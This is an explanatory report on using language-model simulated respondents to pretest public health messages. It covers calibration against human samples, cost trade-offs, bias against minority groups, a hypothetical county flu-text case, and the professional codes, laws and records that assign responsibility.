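Simulating responses to many drafts and then testing the highest-ranked ones on people is safer, because the final decision rests on human answers. The risk is that the model discards the best draft before anyone reads it. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. Competing reminders usually differ only slightly in their effects too, so the model's ranking of them is less precise than it appears.

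An agency can learn how coarse simulated rankings are only by comparing them with human results. A county could send its three top-ranked drafts to the human test along with one picked at random from the rest. If the random draft does as well as the top-ranked ones year after year, the simulation isn't helping the county choose. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers routinely publish how they used simulation to select a design, together with what people then did, so that others can also judge such rankings.

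### Why more simulated respondents do not help

Simulated answers contain two kinds of error. Random error comes from the particular set of simulated respondents and shrinks as their number grows. Bias is the gap that would remain with infinitely many of them. If *b* is the bias, *τ*² the variance of the simulated answers and *N* their number, the mean squared error of the simulated average is

*b*² + *τ*²/*N*.

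Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with an example in which the true share is 40 percent and the simulated share is 60 percent. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is 20.6 points with 100 simulated respondents and 20.0 with 10,000. A random sample of six people would be about as accurate. In practice, Verasight's error also hardly changed when it increased its simulated sample tenfold.

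The larger simulated sample is also more misleading. When the simulated estimate is 60 percent but the true figure is 40 percent, a 95 percent confidence interval based on 10 respondents is wide enough to include the true figure. With 24 or more respondents, the interval excludes it, and with 10,000 it runs from 59 to 61 percent. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of simulated answers. To find the limit, they take similar past questions with known human answers and increase the number of simulated answers until the intervals miss too many of the human ones. On average, the resulting intervals contain the true answer as often as intended, provided that the new question resembles the old ones.

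Using several models does not remove the bias either. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a model's accuracy as the size of the random sample of people that would be equally accurate. On 961 questions from older surveys, the best of 16 models was as accurate as a sample of 23 people, and all 16 combined were as accurate as a sample of 25. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, single models matched samples of between 7 and 49 people. The models mostly made the same mistakes. When the best one was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time, so agreement between two models is poor evidence that either is right.

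Bang and colleagues also show how to pool a model with a human sample, by counting its prediction as if it were a number of extra people. If a model counts as 23 people, adding it to a survey of 200 is on average as good as surveying 223. But the figure of 23 is an average over many questions, and the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. If the model is 20 points off on the county's reminder, pooling shifts the estimate from a survey of 200 people by 2 points in the wrong direction. With only 20 people, it shifts the estimate by 11. Pooling is therefore most dangerous for small samples, where an agency would most like help.

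### Correcting the model with real answers

Calibration avoids this bias by using the model only to adjust for chance differences between the human sample and the population. The county surveys *n* real residents and records their traits. It then has the model answer for the same *n* residents, based on their traits alone, and for *N* other profiles drawn from the same population. The calibrated estimate is

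human average + *λ* × (simulated average for the *N* profiles − simulated average for the *n* residents).

The weight *λ* controls how much the simulated answers count. If the model is too optimistic by the same amount in both groups, the error cancels in the subtraction. Other errors cancel on average, because both groups come from the same population.

Suppose 44 percent of 200 real residents say they will get the shot. The model predicts 55 percent for these same residents and 60 percent for 10,000 others. Its prediction for the 200 is 11 points too high, but the 5-point gap between its two predictions suggests that the 200 happen to include slightly too many people of the kinds who tend to refuse. Giving that gap a weight of 0.4 raises the estimate from 44 to 46 percent (44 + 0.4 × 5).

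The best weight is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. Let *σ*² be the variance of people's answers and *ρ* the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers for the same people. The variance of the calibrated estimate is

*σ*²/*n* − 2*λρστ*/*n* + *λ*²*τ*²(1/*n* + 1/*N*).

This is smallest when *λ* = *ρ*(*σ*/*τ*) × *N*/(*n* + *N*). Putting that weight back into the formula gives

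(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 − *ρ*²*N*/(*n* + *N*)].

The first factor is the variance of the human average alone, and the second is the fraction of that variance that remains after adding the simulated answers. With *n* = 200, *N* = 10,000 and *ρ* = 0.4, the second factor is 0.843, so the 200 people provide as much precision as about 237 people would without the model (200/0.843). In the example above, the margin of error falls from 6.9 points to 6.3. With *ρ* = 0.2, the 200 people provide only as much precision as about 208.

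| Correlation (*ρ*) | 200 people plus 200 simulated | Plus 1,000 | Plus 10,000 | Plus unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 204 | 207 | 208 | 208 |
| 0.4 | 217 | 231 | 237 | 238 |
| 0.7 | 265 | 338 | 385 | 392 |

Using more than 1,000 simulated respondents adds little when their answers correlate weakly with human answers, which is the realistic case. The average correlation for digital twins was about 0.2.

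The bias *b* does not appear in the formula, so a model can be inaccurate and still useful. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, point out that a model whose answers are all too high by the same amount could be corrected perfectly. A model that gives everyone the true average looks accurate but adds no precision, because its answers don't distinguish one person from another. Flattening therefore removes the variation between people that calibration needs. In the two surveys they studied, the best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one and 40 of 133 in the other, so the model didn't help with those questions.

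### How much precision agencies can expect

Real applications have produced small gains. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) combined human and simulated decisions about moral dilemmas. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones increased the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.35 for that increase. The gains in the Swedish vaccination trial were of similar size.

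Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested calibration on an American diet survey and two opinion questions. Their four ways of simulating answers missed the true averages by 35 to 86 percent before correction and by 3 to 5 percent after correction with answers from 100 people. Those 100 answers alone would have been nearly as accurate. The best weights for the simulated answers were only about 0.05 to 0.3, and adding those answers helped as much as surveying 1 to 7 more people on average, and 14 at best. Giving the simulated answers full weight made the estimates less precise, as if the study had lost a third or more of its human participants.

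These gains may be worth less than the simulation costs. Stewart paid participants $3 each, so 8 extra people would cost about $25 and 37 would cost about $110. At one cent per simulated answer, simulating the 200 residents and 10,000 others costs $102. The county would lose money with a correlation of 0.2 and roughly break even with 0.4. With only 1,000 others, the simulation costs $12 and saves about $21 in participant payments at the lower correlation or $92 at the higher one. These figures exclude staff time.

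Calibration also works for treatment effects. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes free software that corrects the averages of both groups in a randomized experiment. The software can also use the model's prediction of how each person would respond with and without the message. In the worked example, an agency has $5,000 and pays $5 per person and one cent per prediction. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated profiles, which reduces the standard error by more than a quarter compared with 1,000 people alone. But the example uses invented data in which predictions and answers correlate at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. With a correlation of 0.2, the recommended mix would be about as precise as a sample of 1,006 people, hardly better than the 1,000 people the agency could recruit with the same budget.

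If a trial needs 6,500 recipients per version, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce that number by about 260, and a correlation of 0.4 would reduce it by about 1,000. When the message is sent by text and vaccination records already exist, adding recipients may be cheaper than running the model.

### Whom the human sample must include

The guarantee holds only if the human sample and the simulated profiles come from the same population and the model has not used the human answers it is supposed to predict. An experiment must also assign messages at random. The human sample must be large enough to estimate the weight, preferably with the sample split in two and each half used to set the weight for the other.

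Calibration depends most on how representative the human sample is. If the people who join a panel are 6 points more willing to get vaccinated than similar people who don't, the human average is 6 points too high, and calibration doesn't correct the error. Adding simulated respondents only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. Weighting can correct for recorded differences such as age, but not for a difference in trust that nobody measured. Calibration also brings the estimate closer to what people would say in a survey, which may differ from what they do.

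An estimate can be right for the whole population but badly wrong for a group within it. In the earlier photo ID example, the model overestimated migrants' intentions by 19 points and was accurate for everyone else. Subtracting the average error of 1.5 points from every simulated answer would still put migrants at 42.5 percent, when the true figure was 25. Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the diet survey, where an overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they checked but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

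The county therefore needs answers from real migrants to correct the simulated ones. A random sample of 200 residents would include about 16 migrants. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of only 0.2, adding the simulated answers would give an estimate no more precise than one from 17 migrants alone. If the county instead recruits 60 migrants and 140 others, the standard error for migrants falls from about 11 percentage points to under 6. The overall estimate, weighted to match the population, becomes less precise, as if it came from 163 people instead of 200. That loss seems acceptable for a group that a message might drive away.

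Simulated answers for groups look more promising when the prompt includes the real result for the whole population. On American polls, Bang and colleagues found that adding this result made their strongest model as informative as a sample of 163 group members, up from 27 without it. The groups were defined by traits such as age, party and ideology, and their opinions are widely published. In surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 people per question. Bang and colleagues advise keeping human samples for underrepresented groups and high-stakes questions.

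### Dividing the budget

A pretest usually has several questions, and the model will help with some more than others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose giving each question a number of human answers proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after calibration. If that variance is 0.24 for "Will you go?" and 0.06 for "Is the address clear?", the first square root is twice the second, so the county should split 300 answers into 200 and 100. Questions that matter more, or cost less to ask, get a larger share.

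The remaining variance is unknown before the survey, so they predict it from earlier surveys that have both human and simulated answers. In their tests, this reduced squared error by 10 to 11 percent compared with splitting people equally between questions and using no model. Most of the gain came from changing how many people answered each question. A small county without an archive of past surveys can't use this method, but it could adjust the split during fieldwork, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes.

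Some agencies may want to use some of their human answers to fine-tune the model rather than for correction. With 1,000 human answers from the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20 percent for fine-tuning and 80 percent for correction. The two sets must not overlap, because a model looks more accurate than it is on answers it was trained on.

Showing the model real results from the same survey can also help. In tests by Bang and colleagues, the best model's estimate was as useful as answers from 31 people without these results, 39 people with three of them, and about 50 with half of the survey. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped. When a poll had asked exactly the same question a few weeks earlier, its result was as useful as answers from 286 people, far more than any model achieved alone. An agency should therefore look for earlier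 human answers to its question before it pays for simulated ones.

### A procedure for the flu reminder

The county first simulates reactions to all its drafts, say 20. Staff read the replies for objections, fix what they can, and choose three drafts, plus a fourth at random, to test on people. They ignore statistical significance in the simulated results. Before the survey, they also interview some migrants and other residents the health department struggles to reach, because calibration can correct an average but can't reveal an objection that no one has raised.

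Next, the county writes down what it will do before it sees any human answers:

- the main question, the comparison between drafts, and the smallest difference that would change its choice
- the number of people to recruit from each group, and how it will weight them
- the model version, the prompt, the rule for turning replies into scores, and the number of simulated respondents
- the method for calculating the weight, and a commitment to report the human-only estimate alongside the calibrated one

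Without such a record, staff could try different prompts until the calibrated result favored the draft they already liked. The county then recruits residents, assigns each one a draft at random, and runs the model on their traits but not their answers.

The first 100 or so human answers show whether the model is worth keeping, but they give only a rough estimate of the correlation. A measured 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0.22 to 0.55. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which is about models that grade text, warns that overestimating this agreement leads researchers to recruit too few people. The county should therefore plan with the low end of the range. If it needs the precision of 237 people and relies on the measured 0.4, it will recruit 200, but if the true correlation is 0.22, those 200 will give the precision of only 210.

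The county should stop using the model for an estimate when the calibrated estimate's variance is no smaller than the human-only estimate's, when recruiting the respondents it replaces would cost less than the simulation, or when the human sample is already large enough to settle the choice. If the vendor changes the model, the old correlation between simulated and human answers no longer applies, and the county has to measure it again. If the human sample includes too few members of a group to check the model's answers for that group, the county should publish no simulated figure for it and spend the money on recruiting more members.

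## Who answers for a simulated pretest that misleads a campaign

By early December 2026 there was no public record of a simulated pretest misleading a health campaign. This is weak reassurance, because agencies rarely disclose how they tested a message, and a message that harms one community can still look successful overall.

The closest published cases come from outside health. The Decision Lab's *Synthetic Focus Groups* describes a podcast, sponsored by *The Times*, that asked a simulated focus group which new features it would like. The simulated listeners suggested AI summaries and explainers, but the podcast's real listeners were deeply skeptical of AI add-ons. In August 2026 an organization admitted that it had invented polls as a "short-term social experiment". The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) reports that at least one news outlet, some poll aggregators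 and a political candidate had shared the results as real. These polls were fabricated rather than simulated, but they show that invented answers can spread widely before anyone checks them. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne had already decided to exclude simulated polls, as it explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a county plans to text 40,000 residents who have not had a flu shot. It hires a communications agency, which tests the drafts on a vendor's simulated audience that runs on a large developer's language model. The winning draft reads: "Our records show you haven't had your flu shot. Your free shot is ready at Elm Street Pharmacy." Responses from simulated residents in every group are favorable, and the county sends it.

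Four thousand of the recipients live in Eastside, a mostly Black neighborhood where the county hospital has sued many patients over unpaid bills. A county text that begins "Our records show" looks to them like the start of a debt notice, so some who would have gone to the pharmacy now stay away.

| Vaccinated within six weeks | Eastside (4,000) | Everyone else (36,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
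| If the county sends no text | 24% | 30% | 29.4% |
| If the county sends the text | 20% | 32% | 30.8% |

The text adds 720 vaccinations elsewhere and prevents 160 in Eastside. As in the photo ID example, the overall gain hides the harm.

Such an error is plausible, since Smith found digital twins especially inaccurate for Black adults. But even a model that imitated Black Americans well on average could have missed this problem, because the reaction depends on what one hospital did in one neighborhood.

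### What each party knew and could have checked

The model's developer knew the least about the campaign. It had never seen the text, and it could not test its model on every message customers might write. It could have measured how well the model generally imitates different groups and published the results. It also decides when to change or retire a model, which affects whether anyone can repeat the pretest.

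The vendor knew where its profiles came from, what prompts it used and how many real people from each group it had compared with its simulated respondents. If it advertised an accuracy figure from a national sample, it could have calculated the figure for Black respondents too. Buyers can seldom do this. According to Naxion's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* (2026), vendors give outsiders little access for rigorous testing, so most evaluators have tested simulated respondents they built themselves. Published studies may therefore reveal little about the product the agency bought.

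The communications agency chose the tool and knew that nobody from Eastside had read the draft. It could have asked the vendor for results by group, but phoning a few residents would probably have helped more, as talking to a few migrants would have in the photo ID example.

The county had the most important information, but it was spread across its staff. The hospital's billing office knew about the lawsuits, and the vaccination team knew that uptake in Eastside was low. The official who approved the text may not have known either fact. The county was also the only party with vaccination records, so nobody else could have measured the harm.

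Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the county, which chose to send the text and could have found out how Eastside would react. The agency shares responsibility if it presented the simulation as a sufficient pretest. The vendor's share depends on whether it hid poor results for Black respondents or never looked for them.

### Why the harm may go unnoticed

Eastside's vaccination rate of 20 percent would not alarm anyone, because the neighborhood usually lags behind the rest of the county and its rate may vary by a few points from year to year. Few people complain about a text they have deleted. To see the damage, the county has to compare Eastside residents who got the text with similar residents who did not.

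If the county withheld the text from a random tenth of all recipients, 400 people in Eastside would not get it and 3,600 would, giving the county only a 43 percent chance of detecting the 4-point drop there. Texting a random half of Eastside first and the other half six weeks later would raise that chance to 86 percent. But the county would have to decide in advance to watch Eastside, and the favorable pretest gave it no reason to.

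If the county compares twenty neighborhoods in this way, chance alone will produce about one false alarm. The county should therefore follow up any suspicious result with phone calls in that neighborhood before drawing conclusions.

### What the professional codes require

The research industry's codes already cover much of this case. The ICC/ESOMAR (2025) international code, issued by the International Chamber of Commerce and a global research association, requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic personas and how much human oversight there was. Researchers must also disclose gaps in how their data represent the target group and, on request, let clients arrange independent checks. A "client" can be a department of the same organization, so the code also covers a government team that runs a simulation for colleagues in another department. Everyone who contributes is responsible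 in proportion to their "activities, expertise and control", and a client must ensure that its contractors comply.

Britain's Market Research Society (MRS) requires more proof. Its *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) says practitioners must get the client's consent before using synthetic data, keep records of their prompts and how they dealt with bias, and be able to show that their conclusions are valid. A vendor with no evidence about respondents like those in Eastside could hardly show this. The guidance also advises against using AI-generated data whose origins are in doubt. Read strictly, this would rule out most commercial language models, because their developers do not disclose all their training data.

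Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), as amended in June, only human beings count as participants, and members should not call AI-generated answers a poll or a survey. Members must tell clients and the public how they generated the answers and when researchers validated them, or disclose that they do not know whether anyone did. In the hypothetical case, an AAPOR member at the agency would have had to ask the vendor about validation or admit to not knowing.

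It is less clear whether AAPOR's code covers an internal pretest. The code defines research as collecting information "from or about" people, and simulating a reaction to a text arguably collects none. The duty to label AI-generated cases applies to "a purported study of public opinion", so a vendor that sells "message optimization" could argue that the duty does not apply to it. AAPOR's report *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026) accepts simulated respondents as a way to find faults in a questionnaire, such as broken question routing, but calls the risks of replacing people with them "profound". It describes models as especially weak on marginalized groups and emotionally charged topics, and the Eastside text involves both.

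Enforcement is the main weakness of these codes. MRS investigates complaints that its members or partner companies have broken its code, and it can withdraw membership (Harding and Corney, 2026, *Research Policy & Standards Webinar*). That penalty has little force against a developer, vendor or health authority that never joined. A complainant also has to know that a simulated pretest took place, and nobody in Eastside would. A county can partly solve this by writing one of the codes into its contracts, which ICC/ESOMAR encourages. MRS plans to start consulting members on a revised code in late 2026 or early 2027.

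### What the law reaches

Laws on government AI mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit. Their strictest rules tend not to cover a tool that helps choose the wording of a text message.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Does it reach a simulated pretest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget, memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies | List AI uses every year, and test and monitor "high-impact" ones | A federal agency would probably have to list it, but it is unlikely to count as high-impact. Counties are exempt. |
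| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other national bodies | Publish a record of tools that strongly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly | Only if the pretest strongly influences such a decision |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Organizations that supply or use AI in the EU | Meet strict duties for listed high-risk uses, and label some AI content | Testing the wording of a health message is not on the high-risk list. |
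| UK Equality Act 2010, section 149 | Public authorities | Consider how their actions affect people of different races, ages, sexes and so on, including disabled people | Yes, as part of planning the campaign |
| US Civil Rights Act 1964, Title VI | Recipients of federal money | Do not discriminate by race, color or national origin | In principle, but individuals can sue only over intentional discrimination. |
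| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Most companies | Do not deceive customers | It covers the vendor's claims about its product, but not the county's text. |

Procurement rules add little on their own, so a county has to write its own requirements into the contract. A companion American memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, applies to federal agencies, and British guidance suggests questions for buyers to ask suppliers.

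The British equality duty could matter most. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached it by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the police, because a public authority cannot pass the duty to a supplier. A British health authority that relied on a vendor's assurances about minority respondents would be in a similar position. The parallel is imperfect, since facial recognition singles out individuals in the street, while a simulation only affects the wording of a message. The duty also concerns how an authority reaches its decision, so it could fulfil the duty and still send a harmful text.

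Vendors are more exposed to action over their advertising. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. Independent tests had put its accuracy on general text at 53 percent. The Commission's order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. Britain's advertising code similarly requires marketers to hold evidence for objective claims before they publish them. A vendor that says its simulated audience is "90 percent accurate" makes the same kind of claim. But a regulator may find it hard to prove the claim false, because the vendor can often choose a lenient measure on which it is true, such as agreement on a three-point scale.

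Data protection law applies earlier, when someone builds digital twins from real people's records. In May 2026 the French regulator fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million over two health databases. Harding and Corney stress that data legally remain health data if whoever holds the key can still identify the patients, so a vendor that only replaces names with codes is not exempt. They also describe a British tribunal ruling that entering confidential material into an open AI tool such as ChatGPT places it in the public domain. An agency that pretests a message about an unannounced vaccine recall in such a tool would therefore risk breaching confidentiality.

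### Deloitte's refund and a ruling against Google

The closest precedent for a government client receiving faulty AI-assisted work comes from Australia. Deloitte charged about A$440,000 for a report on the system that penalizes welfare recipients for missing their obligations. The report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. After Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model. In 2025 it repaid the last installment of its fee. The government department said the report's recommendations still stood.

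The company that signed the report had to answer for it, and the developer of the model did not. In the hypothetical case, the communications agency would probably be in Deloitte's position if the county could show a breach of contract. That would be harder to show, because nobody can look up a simulated resident who called the text "friendly and helpful" the way they can look up a reference to see whether it exists. Pretests also usually stay in an agency's files, whereas Rudge could read the Australian report because the department had published it. A refund would compensate only the county, and Eastside would still have 160 fewer vaccinated residents.

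A German court went further in holding a company responsible for what its model wrote. In May 2026 the court, in Munich, granted a preliminary injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had wrongly linked two publishing companies to fraudulent schemes. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the sources. By the same reasoning, a vendor could not excuse a misleading result by saying the client should have checked it. But the Munich case concerned false statements about named companies, which could sue over the damage to their reputations, whereas a simulated pretest names nobody. The decision was also not yet final when Harding and Corney described it.

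### Simulation is not consultation

Even if a model had predicted Eastside's reaction perfectly, the county would not have asked anyone there. The political column *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026) makes this point about campaigns that ask a model what undecided voters think. The answer may be right, but "no voter actually gave it." A real resident, unlike a simulated one, can refuse to take part, change the subject, or ask why the hospital is suing her neighbor. The county also owes nothing to a simulated resident. Research ethics, by contrast, started from a relationship with people who agree to take part. *Market Research Society Overview of Code of Conduct*, a summary of the MRS code published by Bath and North East Somerset Council in Britain, begins with the "willing co-operation of the public".

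In an interview with Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, said she fears a feedback loop in which leaders learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public, so that shared reality becomes artificial at its core. Something similar could happen in health. If simulated residents trust the health department more than real ones do, staff will write for people who trust it, and their plans will overlook the distrust that still exists in Eastside.

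Testing a message on people is not consultation either, so this argument proves less about pretests than it may seem to. The people Stewart paid to rate text messages had no say in which ones went out. English courts expect a public body that consults to do so while its plans are still open, give reasons, allow enough time and take the replies into account. A simulated audience cannot meet these conditions and a two-hour rating panel does not, so the county should not describe either one as consultation. This hardly matters if the county only wants to know whether an address is clear. But the hospital was what bothered people in Eastside, and only a conversation with them could have put it on the county's agenda.

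Supporters of simulation reply that the realistic alternative is often no pretest at all. The advertising group WPP makes this case on the page for its persona product, *PersonAI*, where it blames tight budgets for the small number of ideas that companies test. But WPP also promises there to cut research costs by up to 80 percent, which saves money only for clients who already pay for research. Four Agency did replace people with simulation, using four personas "instead of organizing physical focus groups in multiple cities". A health agency can check whether it has done the same by comparing how many people from each community it spoke to in the year before it bought the tool and the year after.

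An agency rarely has to choose between a simulated pretest and no pretest. Online panels are quick, and a few phone calls to Eastside would take an afternoon. The argument that the only alternative is no pretest is strongest for groups that are expensive to reach, such as speakers of a language that nobody at the agency knows, but AAPOR expects simulated answers to be least accurate for those groups.

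Where the alternative really is no pretest, simulation helps only if it doesn't make staff less careful. Suppose that it catches a particular kind of problem with probability *s*. Without any pretest, staff would discover the problem in some other way, such as by asking a local pastor, with probability *q*. After a favorable simulation they may ask less often, so that this probability becomes *q*′. The simulation improves the county's chances only if

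*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*′ > *q*.

For example, suppose *s* is 10 percent and *q* is 30 percent. If staff keep asking as before, the chance of catching the problem rises to 37 percent. If a favorable result halves their chance of finding it to 15 percent, the total falls to 23.5 percent, which is worse than the 30 percent the county would have had without the simulation.

### Conditions proposed for political parties

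The most detailed conditions of use come from politics. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a party may use simulated focus groups. A party that wants to observe how people form their views in discussion needs a human group, however low the stakes. It may use simulation to compare messages, but the requirements rise with the risk. For internal brainstorming, personas based only on a prompt are enough. For limited and reversible decisions, the personas should rest on real data, preferably with some human answers to correct them. For paid media and other high-stakes uses, the party must correct the personas with human answers and test the message on real people before release.

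A text to 40,000 residents belongs in the high-stakes category because the county cannot take it back. Under these conditions, the county could have used the simulation to shorten its list of drafts but not to approve the final version. GovTech Singapore has a similar rule, which treats what personas produce as hypotheses.

Novelli and colleagues propose several safeguards that would also suit health agencies. They want one team to commission a simulation and another to interpret it, someone to have the power to demand a human focus group, and an external audit for high-stakes uses. Their concerns include "results shopping", in which party factions commission simulations until they get the answer they want. Health staff with a favorite draft could do the same. A small county can't form two teams, but someone from its vaccination staff could challenge the results.

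Other conditions need changing for health campaigns. A party can offend a tenth of the electorate and still win, so it may reasonably judge risk by the overall result. A health authority also has a duty to that tenth, so it should judge risk by the group that a message could harm most. The paper also proposes forbidding parties to simulate another party's voters in order to design attacks on it. Health agencies can't rule out simulating their critics, because they need to understand people who distrust vaccines. A close equivalent to the proposed ban on using simulation to keep people from voting would be a ban on using it to keep people away from care, for example to relieve a crowded clinic.

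The conditions also apply in emergencies. If a county discovers at six in the evening that a vaccine batch is contaminated, it can't wait for a focus group. Novelli and colleagues warn that simulations often become unreliable when circumstances change quickly, so a simulated pretest would offer little protection. The county would do better to send a plain warning, phone some residents the next morning, and correct whatever they misunderstood.

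These proposals are based on reasoning, and nobody has shown that they prevent mistakes. They are also inconsistent about medium-risk decisions. The general rule permits personas based on real data, but the paper's worked example requires the party to hold live focus groups to decide which messages to develop further.

Novelli and colleagues also warn that staff who stop running focus groups will, over time, lose the ability to tell polite agreement from real agreement, and that they can't relearn it in a crisis. A large health agency with experienced researchers should take this seriously, but a county that has never held a focus group has no such skill to lose. Novelli and colleagues accept that such organizations may gain from simulation.

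### Records that make responsibility traceable

If someone does notice the drop in Eastside, the county will need to reconstruct what happened. The following records would let it do so.

| Record | What it would show in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and date | Whether a different result today comes from a change in the model |
| Full prompts, including the draft and the questions | Whether the simulated residents saw the real text and knew who had sent it |
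| Profiles and their source | Whether the simulated audience included people like those in Eastside |
| Every run and every reply, including discarded ones | Whether staff repeated the test until they liked the result |
| Human checks, with the number of people from each group | Whether anyone from Eastside read the text |
| Results by group, with the human data behind each comparison | Whether the vendor had any evidence about Black respondents |
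| Name of the person who approved release, and what they had read | Who accepted the gaps in the evidence |
| Monitoring plan and vaccination rates by neighborhood | Whether the county looked for harm |

The codes require only some of these records. MRS members must record their prompts and the sources of their training data, and AAPOR members must disclose any human validation. None of the three codes requires anyone to record who approved the message or what vaccination rates were after its release, so the health authority has to keep those records itself.

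The county should secure access to the remaining records in its contract before the pretest starts, because a vendor may later treat its prompts and profiles as trade secrets. It needs the replies as well as the prompts, because investigators can't rerun the prompts if the developer has retired the model. If profiles come from real patients or interviews, the county should store them securely and publish only a summary.

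The approval record can be short. In the hypothetical case, it might read: "This text was pretested only on a simulated audience. No Eastside residents were interviewed. We have no accuracy figures for Black respondents. The deputy director approved the text on October 5." An official who has to sign that statement before the text goes out may decide to call Eastside residents first.
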